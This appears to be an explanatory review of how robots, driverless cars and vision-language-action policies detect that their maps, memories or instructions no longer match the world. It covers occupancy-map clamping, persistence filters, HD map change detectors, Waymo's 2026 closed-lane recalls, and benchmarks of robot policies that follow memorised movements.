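Once the robot trusts its position, it can update the map. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe widely used open-source software that divides space into small cubes, or cells. It stores the probability p that a cell is occupied as log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A value of 0 means a 50% chance that the cell is occupied. In the experiments, a beam that ends in a cell adds 0.85 to its value, and a beam that passes through subtracts 0.4.

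Suppose 100 beams have passed through a cell, leaving its log-odds at −40, a probability of about four in a billion billion that the cell is occupied. If someone then parks a trolley there, the robot needs 48 "occupied" readings to bring the value above zero, because each reading adds 0.85 and 47 of them add only 39.95.

The software avoids this by clamping the values between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of about 12% and 97%. From −2, three readings are enough.

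| Cell's history | Value | Opposite readings needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 "free", no clamp | −40 | 48 |
| 100 "free", clamped | −2 | 3 |
| 100 "occupied", no clamp | 85 | 213 |
| 100 "occupied", clamped | 3.5 | 9 |

The clamped map adds obstacles faster than it removes them, which is safer for avoiding collisions. Clamping also saves memory, because neighbouring cells that reach the same limit can merge into one. Clamping and merging together improved compression by up to 44%.

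The drawback is that the map becomes less stable. At ten scans a second, a person who pauses in a doorway for 0.3 seconds causes the map to mark the doorway as blocked, even if the robot has driven through it a hundred times. After the person leaves, it takes two scans to clear the doorway, or nine if the person stayed long enough for the cell to reach its upper limit, so a robot avoiding obstacles is delayed by less than a second. But a map used for localisation shouldn't change that easily. Many robots keep a stable map for localisation and a short-lived one for avoiding obstacles.

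A responsive map is also more dangerous when the robot is lost. A robot whose position is half a metre off can draw a false wall in three scans and erase the real one in nine. Without the clamp, these would take about 5 and 21 seconds respectively at the same scan rate, so a stable map only delays the damage. It is safer to stop updating the localisation map whenever the match is poor.

### Estimating how long a feature will last

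OctoMap's update counts readings but doesn't account for the time between them. A chair seen five minutes ago is probably still there, but a robot should be less sure of one it last saw five weeks ago. In *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, Rosen, Mason and Leonard account for elapsed time with a persistence filter, which uses mathematics from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last.

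The filter starts with a prior for how long a feature will survive. If the risk of disappearing is constant, the chance that it is still there after time t is S(t) = e^(−λt), which halves every ln 2 / λ. The filter also needs the detector's error rates. P_M is the chance of missing a feature that is present, and P_F is the chance of reporting one that is absent. If the robot knows the chair was there at time 0 and fails to detect it at time t, then

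P(present | miss) = P_M S(t) / [P_M S(t) + (1 − P_F)(1 − S(t))]

Suppose the chair's half-life is a week and both error rates are 10%. If the robot misses the chair an hour after seeing it, the probability that it is still there is 96%, because a detector error is much more likely than a move. A second independent miss lowers this to 75%, and a third to 25%. If the robot instead comes back after a week, a single miss lowers the probability to 10%. The software removes the feature from the map when the probability falls below a threshold.

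The risk can vary over time. In an office that closes overnight, it can drop to zero every evening. It can also start high and then fall, so that the robot treats anything that has lasted long enough as part of the building.

Rosen and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on one feature at a time. Even with a general-purpose prior, the filter made better decisions about removing features than a rule that followed the latest reading. But the simple rule had a smaller average gap between the estimated probability and the truth when the detector rarely erred or the robot seldom returned.

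A larger limitation is that the original filter treats a vanished feature as gone for good, even though a parked car or an open door can come back. *Perpetua* (2025) adds a matching set of filters for reappearance, models several possible survival patterns at once, and learns their parameters from data. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) uses an extended version of Perpetua that shifts weight between the disappearance and reappearance models.

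The original filter also treats each feature separately, although the corners of a sofa all disappear when someone removes it. *Online probabilistic change detection feature based maps*, by Nobre, Heckman and colleagues, instead treats nearby features as likely to stay or disappear together. The robot can then infer that the whole sofa has gone after failing to detect a few of its features.

All these filters assume the robot looked in the right place. A robot whose position estimate is a metre off will miss every chair in the room and may conclude they have all gone. Linking the features could make this worse, because a lost robot also finds groups of neighbouring features missing together.

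### Switching off constraints that contradict the rest

A robot that builds a map usually estimates its whole path at once. Wheel counters link each position to the next, and recognising a place links two positions that may be far apart in time. The software treats each link as a constraint and looks for the path that minimises the sum of the squared errors. One false recognition can distort the entire map, because a squared error grows without limit.

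Robust map optimisation limits the influence of each constraint. In 2012, the roboticists Niko Sünderhauf and Peter Protzel introduced a version that gives every doubtful constraint a switch s between 0 and 1. The constraint then costs

s² d² + Φ (1 − s)²

where d² is its squared error, scaled by its uncertainty, and Φ is the price of switching it off. The best setting is s = Φ / (Φ + d²). A constraint that fits well stays on, and one that fits badly never costs more than Φ.

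Suppose a robot has driven from one corridor to an identical one 6 m away. Its wheel counters measure the distance as 6 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The software then mistakes the second corridor for the first, which adds a constraint that they are 0 m apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Ordinary least squares gives more weight to the more precise constraint and puts the corridors less than 2 cm apart, merging them on the map. With switches and Φ = 1, accepting the false match adds (6/2)² = 9 to the sum being minimised and switching it off adds about 1, so the software switches it off and the corridors stay separate.

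But the corridors look alike along their whole length, so the false matches accumulate as the robot drives. After 20 of them, switching them all off adds a penalty of about 20, while accepting them still adds only 9. In this example, the software merges the corridors once there are ten false matches, and it may then switch off a correct constraint that contradicts the merger. This happens because the method looks for constraints that agree with one another, and false matches with a shared cause also agree.

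The same weakness appears when furniture moves together. If someone pushes 30 desks half a metre towards the window, the desks all fit a position half a metre off, and the robot can settle on that position because the desks outnumber the walls. If people push the desks in different directions, no wrong position fits many of them, and the robot can still find its true position from the walls even though there are fewer of them.

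### Long-term lidar maps in 2026

*MTD-Map* (2026) treats passing objects and lasting changes in lidar maps as one problem on different timescales. A pedestrian occupies a map cell for a second and a new wall occupies it for years, so one model of how cells switch between free and occupied can cover both. Earlier systems usually removed moving objects within each visit and then looked for lasting changes between visits.

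*ELite++* (2026) and *SEAM* (2026) deal more directly with position errors. ELite++ automatically checks that a new visit lines up with the existing map and gathers evidence over many visits about which cells are permanent. It runs in 11% of the time of the system it replaces. SEAM re-estimates the paths of all visits together and stores its evidence of change with small local maps, so it can reuse that evidence after correcting a path. SEAM's approach seems better when the first alignment is doubtful, because an early mistake can be corrected later.

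Removing stale entries from the map also helps the robot find its position later. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, first published in 2019, notes that obsolete visual features slow matching and can make different places look alike. A map whose low-scoring features were replaced gave more correct matches than a fixed map.

### Maps that record what tends to move

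A robot can better tell a changed world from a mistaken position if it knows which objects tend to move. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot is lost, and a lost robot fails to find any given object where it expects it 90% of the time. If the robot isn't lost, a chair is out of place on 30% of visits, while a wall seems to be missing on only 0.1%, mostly because of sensor errors. Failing to find one chair then raises the chance that the robot is lost to about 3%, while failing to find one wall raises it to about 90%.

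Ghosh (2026), in *Memory for Attention*, uses a map that records this kind of information, though for a different purpose. Each entry has a movability score between 0 and 1, based on the type of object, and a history of observed changes. The robot can't recheck everything, so the software uses these records to decide where to look. If object i changes at rate λᵢ and has importance wᵢ, an approximate calculation sets the frequency of checks as

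fᵢ ∝ √(wᵢ λᵢ)

An object that moves four times as often as another equally important one gets twice as many checks. An exact calculation would never check about 13% of the objects, because they are unimportant and move so often that a fresh entry would soon be out of date.

Ghosh tested this on 951 objects from 40 simulated indoor scenes, with enough capacity to check 6% of them at each step. Using each object's own history reduced the map's importance-weighted staleness by 1.7% to 6.5% compared with using the movability score for the object's type. The gain was largest when objects of the same type behaved very differently. About 1.7 points of the gain came from the scheduling method itself, since that much remained even when the histories held no extra information.

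A simpler rule, which needed no estimate of how often things move, did nearly as well. The robot checked whatever it had gone longest without seeing, weighted by importance. In a simulated fetching task, this rule matched or beat the history-based schedule. When a spoken request such as "a cup" set the importance of each object, the history-based schedule was 2.9% better if an object's type revealed nothing about how often it moved; otherwise, the simpler rule did better.

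Recording movability did little to improve route planning. Routes that avoided changeable areas cut the predicted disruption by about 35%, but in simulated driving they reduced replans by only about 4%, and the robot travelled 14% further.

The histories also depend on how reliably the robot detects objects. From random viewpoints, the detector found an object only 15% of the time on average, and at that rate the history-based schedule did worse than the one based on object type. The object movements were also simulated, so the size of the benefit in a real building depends on how much one chair's movement patterns differ from another's, which Ghosh did not measure.

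## How do driverless cars find out that a road map is wrong?

Many driverless cars carry a high-definition (HD) road map, which records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals to within centimetres or decimetres. Most of the map is labelled coordinates. A lane is the strip between two lines, each with a type such as "dashed white" or "double solid yellow", and a pedestrian crossing is a polygon. Some maps also include speed limits, speed bumps, ground height and which lanes each stop sign applies to.

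*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes several ways a driverless car can use its map. The car can restrict its planned path to the mapped lanes, plan for stretches of road that its sensors can't reach yet, and look up local traffic rules. All of these uses assume that the road hasn't changed since it was surveyed.

### Which mismatches count as map errors

A car on a busy street detects dozens of things that its map doesn't show, and almost none of them are map errors. HD maps leave out other cars, cyclists and pedestrians on purpose, and the car's software detects and tracks them separately. Low sun, worn paint or a van parked across a crossing can also make the camera image differ from the map, even though the road layout hasn't changed. Software that checks the map has to ignore all of these differences.

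Lambert and Hays also set aside temporary changes, such as cones, barriers and closed lanes, and cover only lasting changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. Temporary changes are far more common in cities, but they argue that the car's object detector should handle these, since a cone is an object with a clear outline. A repainted lane, by contrast, can stretch for tens of metres and differ from the map in only one line.

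Such changes are rare. Lambert and Hays divided six US cities into tiles 30 m square and counted the changes over five months of driving by a test fleet. In Pittsburgh, about seven in every 1,000 regularly visited tiles changed in that time, and in Palo Alto fewer than one did. The chance that a car is on a changed tile at any given moment was lower still, at about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000. At one tile every 30 m, a car would meet a changed one about once in 540 km. A large fleet drives that far many times a day. (These figures are for city streets and don't include highways.)

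### Drawing the map and comparing it with the street

One early method, which Lambert and Hays summarise, ran two particle filters side by side. The first located the car from satellite positions and its own measured motion. The second used the measured motion and the lane lines and road edges detected by a camera. Because the first filter didn't use lane lines, an error in the mapped lines could shift only the second estimate. A classifier then used the two sets of possible positions and the innovations (the differences between predicted and actual measurements) to detect signs that the map was wrong.

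Lambert and Hays instead trained a neural network to compare the map with the camera image directly. Their best method works in five steps.

1. The software draws the map as it should look from the car's camera, starting with the road surface and adding lanes, lane lines and crossings on top.
2. It uses lidar to find map elements that something is hiding, such as a crossing behind a bus, and leaves them out of the drawing.
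3. A separate network labels the parts of the camera image that show road, bike lane, lane markings or crossings.
4. The software stacks the camera image, the labels and the drawn map as layers of a single image.
5. A network trained on matching and mismatching examples classifies the stack as "changed" or "unchanged".

The last step takes about 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, though the drawing and labelling take extra time.

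The first step requires the car's position. Lambert and Hays assume that this position is accurate, so their network does not determine whether an error is in the position or the map. It also cannot distinguish an outdated map from one that someone has tampered with.

Training such a network takes many examples of wrong maps, and real ones are hard to find. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving and found enough for 200 recordings of 30 to 90 seconds each, which they kept for the final test. For training and validation, they took about 800 recordings with correct maps and used software to add errors to the maps. The software added or deleted crossings, deleted lane lines, changed a line's colour or pattern, and added bike lanes. Editing a map is much easier than producing a realistic photograph of a changed street.

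The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on changed scenes and the accuracy on unchanged scenes, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What the network received | Made-up changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 84% | 54% |
| Camera and map, processed separately and compared at the end | 81% | 50% |
| Camera and map, stacked | 86% | 68% |
| Camera, labels and map, stacked | 84% | 72% |

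The network in the first row never saw the street, yet it scored 84% on the made-up changes, the same as the network with all three inputs. It had learned to recognise edited maps by their oddities, such as a crossing placed asymmetrically. Real roads don't have the same oddities, so it did little better than guessing on real changes. A high score on made-up changes therefore doesn't show that a network compares the map with the street.

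Stacking the images helped because it lined up each part of the street with the matching part of the map from the start. When the network processed the images separately, it had lost much of the fine detail by the time it compared them, and it recognised only 13% of the real changes.

Lambert and Hays randomly blanked out the map or the labels during training, which forced the network to use all of its inputs. This raised the score on real changes by about another percentage point, to 73%.

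### How many alarms would be real?

The network that scored 73% recognised 72% of the scenes with a real change and correctly passed 74% of the scenes without one. If it checked each tile once and performed equally well on ordinary streets, where one tile in 18,000 has changed, it would have a 72% chance of flagging that tile. It would also flag 26% of the other tiles, or about 4,700. About one alarm in 6,500 would be real.

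For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 26% to about one in 25,000. A car that slowed down at every alarm would be useless, as would a system that sent every alarm to a human map editor. Lambert and Hays acknowledge that such a network was still far from accurate enough to use on a car.

Combining reports from many cars helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. A single alarm multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.72 / 0.26, or about 2.8. With independent errors, ten alarms in a row at the same tile would raise the probability from one in 18,000 to about 60%. But all the cars run the same network, so the errors repeat, as with the dirty lens. A patch of new tarmac that looks like a missing lane line to one car will probably look like that to the next nine.

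These results are from 2021, and image networks have improved a great deal since then. But real changes are still rare, so any detector needs an extremely low false alarm rate or a second source of evidence.

### Networks that take the old map as input

An alarm that only signals a change leaves someone else to find out what changed and redraw the map. Newer networks try to do the whole job, producing an updated map from the sensor data and the old map.

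A network that maps a road from sensor data alone typically starts with a fixed number of empty slots. Over several rounds of processing, it uses the images to fill each slot with a lane or a crossing, or leaves it empty. Engineers commonly add the old map in one of two ways. They can fill the slots with its elements, which the network then adjusts, or leave the slots empty and give the network the old map alongside the images. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, in *ArgoTweak*, found the second way more flexible when the road has changed a lot, although the first can make training more stable.

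With either design, the network can learn to copy the old map. Suppose a scene has 40 map elements, of which two have changed. A network that copies the old map gets 38 right, or 95%. A network that ignores the map and redraws everything from the images might get 32 right, or 80%. Training rewards the higher score, so it favours copying, even though the copied map is wrong about both changed elements.

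The problem is worst if the network is trained only on correct maps. Copying the map then always gives the right answer, so the network can ignore the images and in effect learns that maps are never wrong.

Engineers therefore put errors into the training maps, and the network learns to correct the kinds of errors it was trained on. If they move every point of a lane line by a small random amount, the network can fix the line by smoothing it, again without using the images. If they shift the whole map sideways, the network has to use the images, but it learns only to correct position errors. Deleting elements at random teaches it to fill gaps. If they delete too many, the network stops relying on the map even where it is correct, and can then perform worse than a network that simply copies the map.

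Real changes rarely look like any of these. When a city adds a traffic island, it moves the kerbs, narrows the lanes and shifts the crossing so that they all fit together. Networks trained on random errors can often follow a reshaped kerb or driveway, but they tend to rely on the old map when a junction has a completely new layout, which is where the old map is least useful.

Wild and colleagues tried to close this gap by creating more realistic map errors. They took the recordings from *Trust, but Verify* and edited the maps by hand, producing a plausible older version of each street. They labelled every difference as an insertion, a deletion, or a change to an element's shape, markings, type or connections. To keep the labels consistent, they counted an edit as an insertion or deletion only if it changed how the lanes connect. A widened lane, for example, is always labelled as a change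 of shape rather than a deletion followed by an insertion.

The dataset has 697 recordings for training and 102 for validation, all with hand-edited maps. The final test uses another 111 recordings that contain real changes, for which Wild and colleagues drew the correct current maps.

They first trained the same network with several kinds of old map and scored the maps it produced by average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network puts the right elements in the right places without adding others.

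| Old map used in training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4 |
| Every point moved at random | 73.5 |
| Whole elements deleted or shifted at random | 71.5 |
| Edits made by scripted rules | 76.7 |
| Edits made by hand | 77.7 |

Giving a network an old map of any kind nearly doubled its score. The four networks that had one scored within about six points of each other, but the maps they produced looked very different. The two trained on random errors made only small corrections to shapes, and the one trained on scripted edits mostly changed lane markings. Only the network trained on hand-made edits followed complex changes to the road. These differences barely affected the overall score because most of every street was unchanged, so most of a network's points came from copying the old map.

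Wild and colleagues then scored changed and unchanged elements separately, using a network that also had to name the type of change. The network scored 78.5 on unchanged elements and 14.0 on changed ones. Among the changes, it scored 16.3 on deletions, 7.6 on insertions and 4.6 on changes of shape. The measure is strict because an element earned nothing if the network drew it correctly but named the wrong type of change. When the network only had to detect whether anything in view had changed, its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

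The network can often detect a change that it can't yet draw, which suggests using it to flag places for a person or a second car to check rather than letting it overwrite the map by itself. Limited precision probably explains the shape result, since Wild and colleagues note that current methods often can't separate a small change in a road's shape from noise.

Another experiment compared the networks' accuracy on made-up changes with their accuracy on real ones. The two differed by 36.0 percentage points for the network trained on scripted edits, but by only 3.5 for the one trained on hand-made edits. Engineers can therefore use the hand-edited maps to predict how a network will do on real streets, although the network trained on those maps did not do well there, with a score of 14.0.

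### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

The datasets above focus on permanent changes to city streets. They do not cover temporary freeway closures, which caused repeated trouble in 2026 for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The details come from Waymo's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp on 11 April, drove past them and entered a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five more times there on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

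On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so the recall was a software update.

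Waymo said the events happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It did not attribute any of the events to an error in its map.

Unlike the failures in earlier sections, the second cause lies in how the car chooses its path. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a penalty for every hazard and picks the path with the lowest total. If the penalty for a closed lane is too low compared with that for, say, a truck drifting close, the car can detect the cones correctly and still drive between them. Better detection wouldn't prevent this, so the company would have to change the penalties.

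Waymo's first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the 2 July version gives the details. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures ahead of time and to let its remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one.

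The fix therefore improved both the cars' detection and the information they had beforehand. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why both are useful. Suppose the car detects a closed lane 80% of the time and wrongly reports an open lane as closed 0.8% of the time.

| Information before arrival | Chance lane is closed, closure detected | Chance lane is closed, nothing detected |
|---|---|---|
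| None; 1 lane in 1,000 is closed | 9% | 0.02% |
| Notice of a planned closure, right 90% of the time | 99.9% | 64% |

A car that has been notified of a planned lane closure should stay out of the lane even if it detects no cones. Without that notice, it would still be fairly sure that the lane is open even after correctly detecting them. But a list of planned closures can be wrong in the same ways as a map. A crew may finish early or start in a different lane, and a crash can close a lane that isn't on any list, so the car still has to recognise cones by itself.

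Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. The problem came back in the autumn. Citing the filing for a new recall, number 26E086, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

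California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and announced the ban on 17 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited two recent incidents. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department also cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions.

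The date of the Highway 101 incident is uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts it on 5 November, while the three cars described in the recall papers entered closed lanes on 9 November. If these are the same incident and the later date is right, the 6 November update did not prevent it.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again concerns detection and response, not the map. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public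 Safety’* adds that California's restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

The counts show that the June remedy wasn't enough. Several cars were involved on one day, which suggests a common-mode failure, since every car in the fleet runs the same software. Working out how often Waymo's cars handle a closure correctly would also require the number of closures they passed without trouble.

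### The dispute over detailed maps

Some engineers think driverless cars should carry detailed (HD) maps and keep checking them. Others would have the car work out the road from its sensors, without an HD map.

Supporters of maps argue mainly that sensors can't detect everything. Lambert and Hays, whose project involved the self-driving company Argo AI, point out that a car building its own map as it drives can't include anything hidden from view. Wild and colleagues, who include an engineer at the truck maker TRATON, add that maps generated from sensor data often have less detail and accuracy than maps prepared in advance. In their experiment, the network without an old map scored 39.4, about half the score of the networks with one. Much of that difference came from copying the old map, which is useful wherever that map is right.

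Wild and colleagues accept the objection that people have to draw and label HD maps by hand, which takes a lot of labour and limits where the cars can drive. Lambert and Hays accept that survey vehicles can't visit every street often enough to keep a map current, and that a car that relies too heavily on its map can be confidently wrong. As an example of the alternative, they cite a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at Tesla and favoured driving without HD maps.

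Every map is wrong somewhere, so a car must be able to drive safely where its map is wrong. A further argument against maps is that a car able to do this can presumably drive without a map everywhere, so the map only adds expense and a source of conflict. But the car might stay safe at an unmapped junction by slowing down and leaving extra room, which is practical once in 540 km but not at every junction.

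How much a map helps also depends on what it records. Based on the figures in *Trust, but Verify*, a map of lanes and crossings is correct on more than 99.99% of the city tiles a car crosses, and no network described here comes close to that accuracy from sensor data. For temporary closures, the useful prior is this week's list of roadworks, since a map made months ago won't show them. Waymo has also used its maps to respond to temporary hazards. According to NHTSA, the company's interim remedy in a separate recall over flooded roads combined tighter weather limits with updated vehicle maps.

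Each side can find support in Waymo's record. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a car with an up-to-date list of closures could have avoided the ramps without reading any signs. In the Bay Area, the cones were visible, and a car that recognised them and gave them enough weight would not have needed a list.

The two positions are also closer than they used to be. A network that takes an old map as one of several inputs doesn't have to follow it rigidly, and engineers can train it to work when the map is missing. But the score of 14.0 on changed elements suggests that the network still gives the map too much weight when the images contradict it.

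## Do learned robot policies notice when what they see contradicts what they were told or remember?

The networks that update road maps receive the old map as a separate input, but many learned robot policies have no map. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its prior information about a room comes from its weights, its instruction and any saved notes. When one of these is wrong, no part of a standard VLA calculates the mismatch with the camera images.

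### How a VLA chooses a movement

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is one of the most widely tested VLAs. It controls a robot arm in a repeating cycle.

1. The software divides each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a list of numbers, called a token.
2. A vision-language model (VLM), which learned from images and text before any robot training, processes the tokens in layers. In each layer, a token collects information from other tokens, a step that engineers call attention. The tokens for a patch that shows a bottle can then reflect the fact that the instruction mentions a bottle.
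3. A second network, the action expert, plans the next short series of movements, or action chunk. Its own tokens attend to both the image tokens and the instruction tokens.
4. The chunk starts as random numbers, which the action expert refines over several steps.

Each refinement step has the form

A ← A + δ v(A, o)

where A is the chunk, o stands for the images and the instruction, v is the correction that the network predicts, and δ is the step size. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and starts again. The network learns v from recorded demonstrations, and training rewards it for reproducing the demonstrated movements.

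A VLA outputs a movement instead of a predicted sensor reading, so unlike a Kalman filter, it provides neither the innovation (the difference between predicted and actual readings) nor the covariance needed to test for a conflict. Robots that navigate by written directions have a similar limitation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* that training rewards these robots for choosing an action however uncertain their perception is. Adding measures of uncertainty to such a robot's 3D map raised its success rate by 2% on one benchmark.

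The training data also lack examples of doing nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has carried it out. Some engineers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy never sees a situation where it should wait. As a result, the policy acts as if every instruction were possible, which *Leap-VLA* (2026) calls an "achievability prior".

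### Objects that have moved since training

The prior in the weights mostly records where things were in the demonstrations. Most tests of it use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. VLAs often succeed at more than 90% of these tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, so a policy could score well by repeating memorised movements.

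When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where it usually stood. They also moved objects by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two earlier VLAs, fell to zero beyond 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

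*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in ten models. Adding distracting objects to the scene hardly affected several of them, but moving the target sharply reduced their success.

Newer scores on the LIBERO-PRO tests, from *Leap-VLA*, show how uneven the weakness is. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Object looks different | Object moved | Instruction reworded | Task changed |
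|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0 | 9.5 | 85.7 | 20.4 |
| X-VLA | 79.0 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 6.8 |

The high scores for reworded instructions are weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that ignores its instruction is also unaffected by rewording.

The arm could return to an object's old place for two reasons. The policy might recognise the scene and repeat the movement learned for it, or the word "butter" might trigger a reach to wherever the butter stood in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the scene the same, asking for a different object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed.

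Three of the six VLAs tested went to the location from the scene's original task, regardless of the instruction. The other three, π0.5 and two older related models, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. These three did respond to the instruction, but they used it to select a memorised location instead of an object in view.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

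π0.5 had often located the object even when it reached for the wrong place. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" that fell on the bottle rose from 0% to 30%. In the two older relatives, attention did not follow the bottle.

To find out why the arm didn't follow either, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. The action expert can read the image tokens after they have taken in the object's name, or it can read the instruction directly.

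| Route blocked | Reaches for the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The 29 and the earlier 42 come from the same policy, but the 29 excludes reaches that memorisation could also explain. With the direct route blocked and every object in its usual place, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials. In familiar scenes both routes send the arm to the same place, so ordinary tests can't show that the direct route overrides the image.

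The researchers turned this finding into a correction. At each refinement step, they calculate how much each route contributes:

v_image = v − v(image route blocked)

v_direct = v − v(direct route blocked)

They then replace v with v + a v_image − v_direct, where a sets how much to amplify the image route. This raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. The gap between the two contributions might serve as a crude innovation, since it should grow when the memorised place and the visible object differ. But the method applies the same correction whether or not anything has moved.

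Changing the training data may work better. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes training in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, so a memorised movement no longer earns a reward. On a real robot, successes at positions not in the training data rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts.

### Instructions that differ from the usual task

A new instruction can conflict with what a policy learned in training even when the scene is unchanged. Fei and colleagues took a scene in which the policy had learned to pick up alphabet soup and asked for the tomato sauce beside it. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the soup. When they left the instruction blank, one of the strongest policies did about as well as before on tasks of this type.

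In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer policies and on real robots. The requested object was always visible and within reach.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
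| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future video. An innovation test would need a predicted image to compare with the camera image, but neither policy did any better here. FastWAM skips the prediction while it controls the robot.

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activity, and these could identify the newly requested object with high accuracy. The networks therefore encoded the new instruction, but it rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

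Jang and colleagues found the opposite in a different part of LIBERO. When they gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for another task in the same kitchen, the robots completed the new task in 92% and 96% of trials.

The training data probably explain the difference. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, each training layout belonged to a single task, so a policy could learn to ignore the words. In the kitchen, ten tasks shared one layout, and only the words showed which one to do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in which policies given no instruction at all still performed well in general but did worse in the shared kitchen. Training therefore seems able to prevent policies from ignoring instructions.

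A policy may follow an instruction in this sense with little understanding. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) notes that a recorded episode normally has one instruction throughout, so the instruction may serve mainly as a task label. A label can be used to select a movement, but it doesn't indicate whether the scene allows that movement.

### False premises and impossible requests

An instruction can also be wrong about the scene, as when a robot is told to "pick up the bowl to the left of the plate" and the bowl is on the right. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight VLAs instructions with four kinds of false premise: demands that contradict each other, absent objects, incorrect spatial relations, and physically impossible actions. They paired each run with a valid version of the same task from the same starting position.

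π0.5 completed 94.5% of the valid tasks. With a false premise in the instruction, it still completed the original task 77.2% of the time. When the instruction contradicted itself, the rate was 93.8%, barely below normal.

Sometimes this is what the user would want. A person who says "left" but means "right" may be glad that the robot picked up the usual bowl. But the policy does not detect the mistake, because nothing in it compares the instruction with the scene, and it behaves much the same when the mistake matters.

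A low completion rate doesn't show that a policy noticed the problem either. OpenVLA completed only 22.5% of the original tasks under false premises, compared with 78.7% of the valid ones. Hou and colleagues examined how the robots moved in runs that failed under a false premise but succeeded without one. On average, the arms still moved 59% to 74% as far toward the original target as in the valid run, depending on the policy, and their movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. The robots often started the invalid task as usual and then failed at it, a pattern the researchers call "failed persistence".

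Asking the policy to check the premises first did not reliably help. With that request, π0-FAST completed 21 percentage points fewer of the invalid tasks, but also 39 points fewer of the valid ones.

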